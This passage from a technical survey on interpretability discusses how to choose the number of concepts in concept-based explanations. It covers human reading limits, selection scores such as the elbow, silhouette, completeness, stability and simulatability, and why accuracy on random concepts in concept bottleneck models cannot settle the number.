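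Kondapaneni and colleagues tried between 3 and 250 components. For most species, the match improved up to 25 components and then got worse. The score favours large numbers, because adding a component to a fixed set can never lower the best match. But the factorisation computes a new set for each number, so the components themselves must have changed. A likely reason for the decline is that they broke into fragments, since a component that covers exactly half of a wing patch scores only 0.5. Another possible reason is that the larger factorisations had not finished, since each one was stopped after at most 200 rounds.

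*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports repetition at a much lower number, but this is the number of activation ranges within a single neuron. The method uses k-means to divide each neuron's activations into ranges, from weak to strong. It then searches for the combination of labelled concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", that best matches the image regions in each range. In a test on 50 neurons, using 10 or 15 ranges instead of 5 produced many repeated labels, and fewer than about 30% were new. La Rosa and colleagues settled on five ranges.

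Some repetition is to be expected, because the ranges lie next to each other on a single scale and their labels come from a fixed vocabulary. The result does not suggest that five clusters would be enough for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. A readable label can also be meaningless. The weakest range usually got a label made up of colours or very general concepts, and La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label when they ran the method on untrained networks.

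Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven explainers of an object-recognition network with increasing numbers of concepts. To measure faithfulness, they multiplied each concept's strength in a picture by its importance, added up the results, and used two error measures to compare the sums with the network's own scores for all classes. With four explainers, including ICE and CRAFT, adding concepts helped little or made at least one of the error measures worse. A sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only two methods improved steadily before levelling off, and both represent a concept as a space of several dimensions instead of a single direction.

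This seems to contradict the earlier evaluation of ICE, in which fidelity rose as K went from 5 to 50, because the two experiments measured different things. The earlier one tested predictions from the rebuilt embeddings, without using the importance scores that readers see. Kumar and Ahuja used these scores but did not rebuild the embeddings. Extra concepts can therefore make the reconstruction more accurate without making the explanation that a person reads more faithful.

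Part of the problem may be that methods such as ICE and CRAFT derive the concepts for each class only from images of that class. These concepts describe images of other classes badly, and increasing the number of concepts, K, would not correct this.

### How many concepts people will read

An explanation could have the right number of concepts for the embeddings and still have too many for its readers. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that existing methods used as many as 1,197 labelled concepts, and they tested how many concepts people could handle. They recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth got example pictures for each class and no concepts.

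Each participant worked through ten photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms. For every concept on the list ("bed", "lamp"), they had to mark whether it was present. The marks fed into a score for each of four possible classes, and the participants used the scores to judge which class the network had predicted. The results were as follows (the time per concept is the median time divided by the number of concepts):

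| Concepts | Median time per picture | Time per concept | Present concepts recognised | Highest score matched the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 2.2 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 1.7 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 1.4 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |

Participants with longer lists overlooked more of the concepts that were in the picture. They also spent less time on each concept, so impatience may partly explain this. Their agreement with the network barely changed and was only slightly above the 60.0% of the group with example pictures, who needed 11.6 seconds per picture. Individual results varied so much that these small differences mean little. Guessing would have given 25% agreement.

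Afterwards, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network, and chose the size they preferred. Of the participants, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. Only the participants' preferences support that figure. In the recognition task, performance was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, and no group had more than 32, so the task could not reveal a threshold at 32. The participants also had little background in machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer explanation if it were more accurate. However, the limit could well be lower for concepts found by an algorithm, because readers first have to work out from examples what each one is, whereas all the concepts in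 the study had names.

Researchers still set such limits by judgement. *Clarity* (2026), which evaluates concept bottleneck models, showed study participants at most 70 concepts per picture to avoid overwhelming them. One picture of chaparral, a type of shrubland, had 13 correct concepts. One model selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct. Another selected 54, of which 11 were correct, so a reader would have had to go through 34 more to gain one more correct concept.

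Kondapaneni and colleagues found that about 25 components matched expert features best for most species, but they used 10 because this was close to what they call the human "perception budget". They cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". Miller reviewed experiments in which people identified tones or repeated lists of items from memory, and found that they could typically manage about seven. He also stressed that people can get around this limit by grouping items into larger units. Kumar and Ahuja also cite working memory as a reason to prefer explanations with few concepts.

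The argument from memory limits is weaker for a printed explanation than for a list of spoken digits, because readers can look at a concept again instead of holding all of them in mind. Memory matters more when readers must combine several concepts to understand one prediction. Miller's number is a reasonable guide to how many concepts to show then, but it doesn't predict the results of an experiment with explanations. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not test their 10 components on readers.

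### Why a reading limit is not a limit on K

The 10 components are 10 heat maps for one photograph, so the psychological limit applied to the explanation of a single image. The method later groups the heat maps from all the photographs of a species into clusters, and the number of clusters corresponds to K.

A sparse explanation can have a large K and still be short to read. Suppose one explainer has 500 concepts, of which 6 matter for a typical image, and another has 20, of which 18 matter. The first gives the shorter explanation of a single prediction. This difference could not appear in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, because participants had to check every concept on the list for every picture, so they always had all K concepts to read.

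Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, did separate the two. They explained text classifiers, including one that identified people's occupations from short biographies, and measured how well a reader of the explanation could predict a classifier's output on new texts. They used language models as readers because they ran thousands of experiments. For each method, they tried 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500 concepts, but showed readers only those whose importance exceeded 0.05 for at least one class. The best number was often very high, which Poché and colleagues attribute to this selection, because readers never saw most of the concepts.

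This is the most direct evidence that K need not be limited by how much a reader can take in, but it has gaps. Language models can take in longer texts than people can, and the researchers acknowledge that human readers might rank the methods differently. Some methods also ran out of time with the largest numbers of concepts, so the comparison is incomplete there.

The same distinction appears in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). Explanations of one or two concepts each covered more images than those with three or more, partly because a shorter list of conditions is easier to meet. For most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover all the images. Ten explanations of two concepts each can involve up to 20 different concepts, but a reader has to consider only two at a time.

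Showing only the strongest concepts can leave out part of what led to a prediction, and near-copies increase this risk. Suppose a pattern has an importance of 0.12, and a larger K splits it into three concepts of 0.04 each. With a threshold of 0.05, the explanation includes the pattern before the split but not after it. A reader would see the same gap if K were too small.

The reader does limit K when someone has to inspect every concept, for example to check that none refers to a patient's ethnicity. The limit then depends on how much time they have, as with the auditor who has one afternoon, and not on how many concepts they can hold in memory.

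## Choosing the number by trying several values and scoring them

Users can choose K, the number of concepts, by fitting an explainer with several values, scoring each fit and keeping the best. They still have to decide which values to try, which score to use and how to interpret it. Some scores peak at an intermediate K, so users can pick the K with the highest score. Others keep improving as K grows, unless a penalty for extra concepts offsets the gain, as in the description-length criteria for sparse autoencoders. Without such a penalty, users have to decide how much improvement is enough.

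### Reconstruction error and the elbow

The simplest score is the squared reconstruction error. The best achievable error never rises as K increases, so users look for an "elbow" in the curve of error against K, the point after which more concepts reduce the error only slightly.

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, chose K with a related rule. They study models that write captions for photographs. For a word such as "dog", their method collects the model's embedding of that word from many photographs (3,693 for "dog") and makes each embedding a column of a matrix Z. It then solves

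$$\min_{U,V}\ \|Z-UV\|_F^2+\lambda\|V\|_1 \quad \text{with } V\ge 0 \text{ and } \|u_k\|_2\le 1$$

Each of the K columns $u_k$ of U is a concept, and V contains the strength of every concept in every photograph. The second term penalises large strengths, so the method tends to use only a few concepts at once. The concepts for "dog" include black dogs, long hair and hot dogs.

Parekh and colleagues used K = 20 concepts for every word. On the four words they checked, this was generally the smallest K that at least halved the squared error compared with K = 0. At K = 0 the approximation is zero, so the error is the sum of the squared embedding values.

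This rule works even if the curve has no visible bend, but the 50% is arbitrary, and the starting error depends on how far the embeddings lie from zero. For example, the six points 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 form three pairs, but the rule would stop at K = 1, because one centre at their average reduces the error from 1,063 to 401.5. If the user first subtracted the average from every point, the rule would still give only K = 2.

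The position of the elbow can depend on the range of values tried. Suppose the error with K concepts is 100/K, which falls smoothly. One way to locate the elbow is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and take the point farthest below it. If the user tries every K from 1 to *n*, the slope of the line is −100/*n* and the slope of the curve is −100/K². The gap is widest where the slopes are equal, at K = √*n*. The elbow is therefore at 5 if the user stops at 25 and at 10 if the user continues to 100, even though the error for each K is the same in both cases.

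Parekh and colleagues also measured whether their concepts repeat one another. They describe each concept by a set of words $T_k$, which they obtain by passing the concept vector through the language model's output layer. The overlap of a whole set of concepts is

$$\text{Overlap}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\neq k}\frac{|T_l\cap T_k|}{|T_k|}$$

Overlap is the average fraction of a concept's words that another concept shares. With K = 20, it ranged from 0.086 for "dog" to 0.177 for "bus". K-means had much more overlap (0.37 to 0.50) and PCA had almost none. Low overlap does not make concepts useful, though. PCA's overlap for "bus" was 0.002, but the words of its strongest concept fitted new photographs no better than random words did.

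Parekh and colleagues compared K = 10, 20, 30 and 50 for "dog" and "cat". The fit between words and photographs stayed high, dropping slightly only at very small K, and overlap generally fell as K grew. Choosing K by overlap would have favoured 50 over 20, but they note that a larger set also means more work for the user.

The overlap can fall even when larger sets contain more repetition, as they did in the experiments, because the formula averages over all pairs of concepts, so duplicates count for less in a larger set. If two of 10 concepts have identical words and the others share none, the overlap is 0.022. If 50 concepts include five such pairs, the same 20% of the concepts are duplicated, but the overlap is only 0.004.

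### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. For point *i*, it is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from point $i$ to the other points in its cluster, and $b(i)$ is the average distance from point $i$ to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The user averages the score over all points for each K and picks the K with the highest average.

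In the six-point example, K = 2 gives the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11, 20, 21}. The point 10 is on average 7.33 away from the other points in its cluster and 9.5 away from those in the other cluster, so its score is (9.5 − 7.33)/9.5 = 0.23. With K = 3, the only other point in its cluster is 11, at a distance of 1, so its score rises to (9.5 − 1)/9.5 = 0.89.

| Point | Score with K = 2 | Score with K = 3 |
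|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 21 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The average then falls to about 0.60 for four clusters, 0.30 for five and 0 for six. Unlike the reconstruction error, the silhouette has a peak, which is at three clusters in this example.

The number of clusters with the highest silhouette can miss finer structure. If the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 are copied a thousand units away, to 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011, there are four pairs, each as distinct from its neighbour as before. But the silhouette is 0.99 for two clusters and 0.90 for four, because the gap between the two copies is much wider than the gaps between pairs within each copy. An explainer whose number of concepts is chosen this way might separate animals from backgrounds but merge all the parts of the animals.

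The score is also defined only for two or more clusters, so it can never show that the data form only one. It assumes that each point belongs to a single cluster, so it does not suit factorisation. It uses only distances between embeddings, so a K with a high silhouette may not give concepts that predict what the network does.

*ConceptExplainer* finds the concepts for each class, then sorts the concepts from all classes into groups. It uses the silhouette to set the default number of groups, rather than K. In one run, it sorted 1,211 concepts from 143 classes. Users can hover over other numbers of groups to see their scores. The choice affects what they conclude about the network, because the tool treats two concepts as similar only if they are in the same group. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user infers from a shared group that the network recognises both zebras and lionfish by their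 stripes. With more groups, the two stripe concepts might have been separated, and the user would not have seen the link.

### Completeness

Completeness measures how much of a network's accuracy the concepts can recover. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it for a set of concept vectors $c_1,\dots,c_K$ as

$$\eta(c_1,\dots,c_K)=\frac{\sup_g \Pr\left[y=\arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\right]-a_r}{\Pr\left[y=\arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right]-a_r}$$

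The concept scores $v_c(x)$ record how strongly each concept is present in each part of the input *x*. A mapping *g* turns these scores back into an embedding, and *h*, the remaining layers of the network, predicts a class from it. $\sup_g$ denotes the highest accuracy over all mappings *g*, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and *f* is the original network. If a network with 50 equally frequent classes has an accuracy of 0.90, and the best mapping from its concept scores gives an accuracy of 0.80, completeness is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.89.

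In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network to serve as *g* and measure accuracy on validation data. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that this training can take a lot of time. It also shows that the accuracy term has a simple form if there is just one concept and both the concept *c* and the prediction *h* are yes-or-no variables, coded as +1 and −1:

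$$S=\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell\in\{-1,+1\}}\big|\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\big|\cdot\Pr(c(x)=\ell)$$

Suppose 40% of images contain stripes, and the network predicts "zebra" for 90% of these and 20% of the rest. The two averages of *h* are 0.8 and −0.6, so S = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84. This is the accuracy of guessing the network's more common prediction for each group, which is "zebra" for images with stripes and "not zebra" for those without.

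The example also indicates why completeness favours a large K. K yes-or-no concepts give $2^K$ combinations, and the best *g* can make a separate guess for each. At K = 20 there are over a million, so most images in a typical dataset could have a combination of their own, and a flexible *g* could memorise the answers. Measuring completeness on validation data guards against memorisation, but it doesn't make completeness peak at a particular K. The best *g* can always ignore an additional concept, so the highest achievable completeness never falls when a concept is added to an existing set.

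Yeh and colleagues plot completeness against the number of concepts but give no rule for where to stop. For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, they ran their method with 70 concepts and did not explain why they chose that number. When the vectors of two concepts had a dot product above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees), they removed one of the two, which left 53 concepts. For film reviews, they used four concepts and reached a completeness of 0.97. In their 2022 overview, they suggest that users label further concepts if completeness is "too low", but give no threshold.

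*GCExplainer* (2021), which explains networks that process graphs, comes closest to using completeness as a signal to change K. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, its concepts had a completeness score of 0.713, against a model accuracy of 0.869, and the paper concludes that more clusters are needed. On an artificial dataset called BA-Community, the score was 0.678, against an accuracy of 0.990. *GCExplainer* attributes this low score to a common background structure that dominated the concepts. A low score therefore shows that something is missing, but increasing K may not fix it.

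An experiment by Yeh and colleagues shows the same thing with known concepts. They generated pictures with up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels, and gave every method the correct number of concepts, K = 5. People then tried to recognise the shapes from example patches. On average, they found all five with the researchers' own method, 3.75 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE, partly because some methods returned the same shape more than once. A user who saw low completeness for k-means and raised K might eventually have found the missing shapes, along with more repeats.

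High completeness can also be misleading. Kumar and Ahuja tested the learned mapping *g*, which has about a million adjustable numbers, with randomly drawn concept vectors on an object-recognition network. The mapping still reproduced the network's top prediction for 97.6% of images. When they instead used the weights of the network's final layer as concepts, which should allow perfect reproduction, the figure was 9.0%. With a different training objective, both sets scored about 6%. The result therefore depends heavily on how well *g* is trained. Many arbitrary directions can together preserve most of the information in an embedding, so completeness may rise with K even if nobody could understand the added concepts.

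### Stability across random restarts

Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from random numbers, and different starts can lead to different concepts. If K suits the data, one would expect repeated runs to find roughly the same ones. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* describes a score for the disagreement between two runs $F_1$ and $F_2$:

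$$\text{diss}(F_1,F_2)=\frac{1}{2K}\Big(2K-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max_{k}C_{jk}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{j}C_{jk}\Big)$$

The entry $C_{jk}$ is the correlation between concept *j* of the first run and concept *k* of the second. The formula matches every concept with its closest counterpart in the other run. For example, if K = 2 and the matching concepts have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, with the other two near zero, each sum is 1.7 and the score is (4 − 1.7 − 1.7)/4 = 0.15. The user repeats this for all pairs of runs for each K and picks the K with the lowest average score. ICE and CRAFT use the same kind of factorisation, so the user could apply the rule to them directly.

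With K = 2, the six points have two equally good clusterings, since the middle pair can join either neighbour, and restarts would alternate between them. With K = 4, there are three, because any of the pairs can be split. K = 3 has a single best clustering, so runs that find it agree. But K = 1 and K = 6 also have only one, so agreement alone cannot rule out these useless extremes, and the user has to exclude them by hand.

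The score also does not detect near-copies. If each run returned the same concept twice, every correlation would be 1 and the disagreement would be 0, the best possible value.

Most experience with this criterion comes from biology. *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* applies a version of it to the activity of 4,345 genes at 55,954 positions in the mouse brain. Stability can have more than one peak in real data. *A computational approach for the functional classification of the epigenome* factorised measurements of 13 chemical marks along the human genome and measured stability with a coefficient that approaches 1 when runs group the data consistently. Stability rose at K = 4, dropped quickly, rose again at K = 7, and then levelled off near 0.99. The researchers chose 7 because it was the smallest value at which the real data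 were significantly more stable than randomised data. This comparison is a useful safeguard, but it adds another rule that someone has to choose.

Restarts also take a lot of computation. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, a review of the method's use in computational biology, 50 to 200 runs are usually enough for a stable clustering. Testing ten values of K would then take 500 to 2,000 fits.

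### Simulatability

The scores so far do not involve a reader. Simulatability measures how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In ConSim, the evaluation by Poché and colleagues that used language models as readers, each test has three phases:

1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in most settings, the important concepts for each class. A concept may appear as the five words that activate it most.
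2. In some settings, the reader also sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text.
3. The reader predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without any explanation of them.

The score is the fraction of correct predictions:

$$\text{acc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\Psi(x_i)=f(x_i)\}$$

Here $\Psi$ is the reader and *f* is the classifier. The researchers chose the 40 texts so that the classifier gets half of them wrong. A reader who always gave the true class would therefore agree with the classifier only about half the time.

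For each combination of dataset and method, Poché and colleagues used two sets of 40 texts to select the best of their seven values of K, from 3 to 500, then reported results on five other sets. Reusing the same texts would have inflated the results, because the highest of seven noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

The researchers chose K using few texts. Two sets contain 40 texts for the reader to predict, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about 7 points, enough to reverse the order of two values of K with similar accuracy. Because the researchers chose one K per dataset and method, they could reduce this noise by pooling results from several classifiers and prompts.

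Non-negative factorisation and independent component analysis (which looks for statistically independent directions) timed out in some configurations with a large K, so in those cases their K came from a shorter list. Non-negative factorisation still ranked first overall in the main experiment, ahead of sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, so access to the largest values of K did not decide the ranking. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition ranked below giving the reader no explanation.

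The definition of importance shows how hiding the less important concepts could make a very high K come out best, as it often did. Poché and colleagues divide the importance of each concept for a class by the sum of the absolute importances of all K concepts:

$$\hat\Phi_{k}=\frac{\Phi_{k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}|\Phi_{i}|}$$

These shares add up to 1 in absolute value, so at most 19 concepts can exceed the display threshold of 0.05 for any one class, whether K is 20 or 500. If importance were spread evenly over 500 concepts, each would have a share of 0.002 and the reader would see none of them. A large K can therefore help only if a few concepts account for much of the importance.

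Under this procedure, the threshold limits the length of the explanation, and K mainly determines how finely the method divides the embeddings before the selection. The best K therefore depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would admit up to 99 concepts per class and might favour a smaller K, since the reader would have many more concepts to understand.

It also means that a K of 500 is not an estimate of how many concepts the classifier uses. Suppose the reader is shown 10 concepts, each with 6% of the total importance. The remaining 40% is spread over 490 concepts that the reader never sees. Those could be near-copies or have no recognisable meaning without affecting the simulatability score. Anyone who reports the best K should therefore also report how many concepts were shown and how much of the importance they covered.

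A reader can also do well without using the explanation. Poché and colleagues found that adding explanations to the prompts made no significant difference when the prompts contained real class names such as "surgeon", probably because the language model could guess the answer from the text. Explanations did help when the classes had names like "Class_0". If explanations make no difference in a test, the test cannot be used to compare values of K.

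Simulatability tended to be higher for methods that were more faithful and less complex, so it seems to depend on a balance between faithfulness and simplicity. Poché and colleagues do not determine where that balance lies. Of the five scores, simulatability still comes closest to measuring whether an explanation serves its purpose, provided that the results from language models also hold for people.

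### The choices and costs that remain

Different scores can lead to different choices of K from the same fits. For the four pairs with the wide gap, the squared error is about two million with one cluster, 202 with two, 102 with three and 2 with four. The silhouette score is highest with two clusters. The elbow is also at two if the curve starts at K = 1, but at four if it starts at K = 2, because the later drops are then visible.

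Even with several scores, the choice may still depend on judgement. *Early HHV-6 IgG and IgA responses during acute SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a study of antibodies and long COVID, tried factorisations with 4 to 12 factors and considered error, stability and a measure of biological relevance. Improvements levelled off at about 6 or 7 factors, and the study used 8. That may well be sensible, but another team could have used the same curves to justify 6.

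Kumar and Ahuja propose choosing the number of concepts, K, at which their measure of faithfulness levels off. The measure levelled off for only two of their seven explainers, MCD and HU-MCD, so it is unclear which K to choose for the other five. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, so a comparison at a single K could have favoured either one.

The total fitting time depends on how the user spaces the values. If fitting time is proportional to K, as it is for VALC, trying 10, 20 and so on up to 100 takes 5.5 times as long as fitting K = 100 alone. With 50 restarts per value, it takes 275 times as long as a single fit at K = 100. Widely spaced values take less time. The seven values in ConSim add up to 738, so trying all of them would take only about 1.5 times as long as fitting K = 500 alone. However, that list has nothing between 150 and 500, so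 it can give only a rough idea of the best K.

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search. Its explainer, HU-MCD, cuts each image into segments with a general-purpose segmentation model, then sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. This requires only one fit, and the number adapts to how detailed the images are. But a whole collection can contain more concepts than a single image has segments. If every photograph of a frog has five segments but the backgrounds include leaves, water, sand and human hands, five clusters will be too few.

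## Classifiers built on concepts: why accuracy cannot choose the number

A concept bottleneck model predicts the class from its concepts alone. With enough concepts, it can be accurate even if none of them has anything to do with the images, so adding concepts until accuracy stops rising is not a reliable way to choose their number, K.

### How a concept bottleneck model gets its concepts

In these models, a concept layer turns an image's embedding into K scores, one for each concept. A label predictor, usually linear, then turns the scores into a class. "Soft" models pass on the scores as continuous numbers, while "hard" models round them to yes or no. People can correct a score and let the model predict again. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who indicates that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

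In early versions, people drew up the list of concepts and marked which ones each training image contained. This is expensive, so many later models use a list written by a language model. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-4 for a given number of visual parts of each class, such as a bird's beak, and then for a given number of typical characteristics of each part, such as "pointed". With five parts and four characteristics, every class gets up to 20 concepts. The user therefore sets K through the two numbers in the prompts.

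Language models also propose concepts that no image can show. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found "warm to the touch" in a list for photographs of skin lesions. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) runs an object detector on the training images and drops every concept the detector never finds.

Other methods extract the concepts from an existing classifier. De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on its embeddings, and GPT-4.1 then names the concepts and labels example images. This costs about $0.16 per concept, or $420 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet. To keep the labelling affordable, they limit the autoencoder's dictionary to four times the length of an embedding. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) extracts concepts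 with CRAFT and sets K to 0.5, 1, 3 or 5 times the number of classes. In all these cases, K depends on prompts, filters, budgets or multiples that people chose.

### Why 512 meaningless concepts can lose nothing

Let *z* be an embedding of *d* numbers, and let the concept layer compute the scores

$$s = Cz, \qquad C \in \mathbb{R}^{K \times d}$$

Each row of C is one concept. Suppose the entries of C are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, so the concepts have no meaning. A linear classifier on the embedding computes the class scores $Wz + b$. Can a classifier that receives only *s* do as well?

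If K is at least *d*, it can. C then has full column rank "almost surely", which means with probability 1: its columns would have to be linearly dependent for the rank to be lower, and random Gaussian draws produce this with probability zero. A matrix with full column rank has a left inverse:

$$C^{+} = (C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}, \qquad C^{+}C = I$$

Inserting $C^{+}C$ into the original classifier changes nothing, so

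$$Wz + b = WC^{+}Cz + b = (WC^{+})s + b$$

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the concept scores, with weights $WC^{+}$. It gives every image the same class scores as the original, so 512 meaningless concepts are enough to keep the original accuracy when *d* = 512.

For example, a classifier on two-dimensional embeddings $(z_1, z_2)$ might answer "cat" when $2z_1 - z_2$ is positive. Suppose two concepts, arbitrarily named "umbrella" and "Tuesday", have the scores $z_1 + 2z_2$ and $3z_1 + z_2$. Subtracting the umbrella score from the Tuesday score gives $2z_1 - z_2$, which is the original rule. A classifier built on these concepts is therefore as accurate as the original, but its explanation for "cat" is that the Tuesday score is higher than the umbrella score.

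With fewer than *d* random concepts, some information is lost, but the loss shrinks steadily. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in reproducing a linear classifier with weights *w* satisfies

$$E(K) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{K}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } K < d$$

and is zero from K = *d* onwards. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is a constant that reflects how widely the embeddings vary. The fraction arises because K random directions capture, on average, K/*d* of the squared length of any fixed vector *w*. At K = 256 and *d* = 512, the bound has fallen by half. Accuracy can recover much faster than this, since a prediction stays correct as long as the right class still has the highest score.

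Any set of concepts with full column rank allows the same accuracy as the embedding, whether the concepts are meaningful or not. If accuracy levels off near K = *d*, the user learns something about the length of the embedding but nothing about how many concepts the images contain. The completeness score has a similar weakness, as the test with randomly drawn concept vectors showed.

### Experiments with random phrases

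Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, state the proposition that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the embeddings, it can very probably still separate them using random concept scores once the number of concepts, K, is on the order of the embedding dimension, *d*. To test this, they joined one to five random words from an English word list into phrases such as "river bright stone". The image-and-text model CLIP turned each phrase into a vector of 512 numbers, and the concept score was the similarity between that vector and an image's embedding.

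Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.46% with eight random phrases, 89.78% with 64 and 92.63% with 512. A linear classifier on the full embeddings reached 94.59%. The remaining gap at 512 phrases is consistent with the derivation, which shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Phrases with similar CLIP vectors probably make those weights harder to find.

They also compared random phrases with concepts from LaBo, an earlier method that uses a language model to write the list:

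| Images | K | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% |
| Bird species | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.82% | 72.86% | 73.03% |

Real concepts were no better than random phrases on ImageNet, where K exceeds 512, but almost 13 percentage points better on bird species. This pattern fits the theory, although the datasets differ in more than K, so the table alone cannot show that K caused the difference. Accuracy can also mislead, since someone who judged LaBo by how close its accuracy came to the full embedding's would conclude that its ImageNet concepts were the best of the six sets.

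### Information leakage

In this problem, which researchers call information leakage, concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean. Sun and colleagues describe a model that tells dogs from cats by small differences in the scores for "head" and "tail", although both animals have both. Rounding the scores to yes or no prevents the exact rewriting described above but does not stop leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that adding meaningless yes-or-no concepts could still improve a model's performance.

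Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

Here *y* is the class, *c* the true concepts and $\hat{c}$ the model's scores. H is uncertainty, so the formula measures how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the class once the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on both the true concepts and the scores.

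On artificial data, Makonnen and colleagues' estimates of leakage were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, which seems to contradict the results with random phrases. But a larger K can either increase leakage, because additional scores provide more room for hidden information, or reduce it, because the true concepts already contain more of the information about the class. The experiment is weak evidence about K, because Makonnen and colleagues built the leakage into the data by formula, and the settings with 50 concepts included stronger leakage. A user also couldn't easily choose K by this measure, since it requires the true concepts for every image.

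### Counting the concepts that affect a class

One repair is to restrict how many concepts the label predictor may use, whatever the value of K. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\{W_{lk} \neq 0\}$$

L is the number of classes, and $W_{lk}$ is the weight of concept *k* for class *l*. To reach a given NEC, they penalise large weights during training and then delete the smallest ones. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a person can inspect every concept behind a class. The table gives the accuracy at this setting for random concepts, for Label-free CBM (an earlier model with a list from a language model) and for their own model, VLG-CBM:

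| Images and embedding model | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| Bird species, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In most rows, random concepts do far worse than real ones, but with ResNet-18 the random ones beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. This network had already learned to separate the bird species, so even a few random directions in its embeddings probably distinguish them well. A limit of five concepts therefore does not always prevent leakage.

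Showing only the top five concepts of a model that uses many more is not equivalent to training a model to use only five. On the bird photographs, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of those of VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

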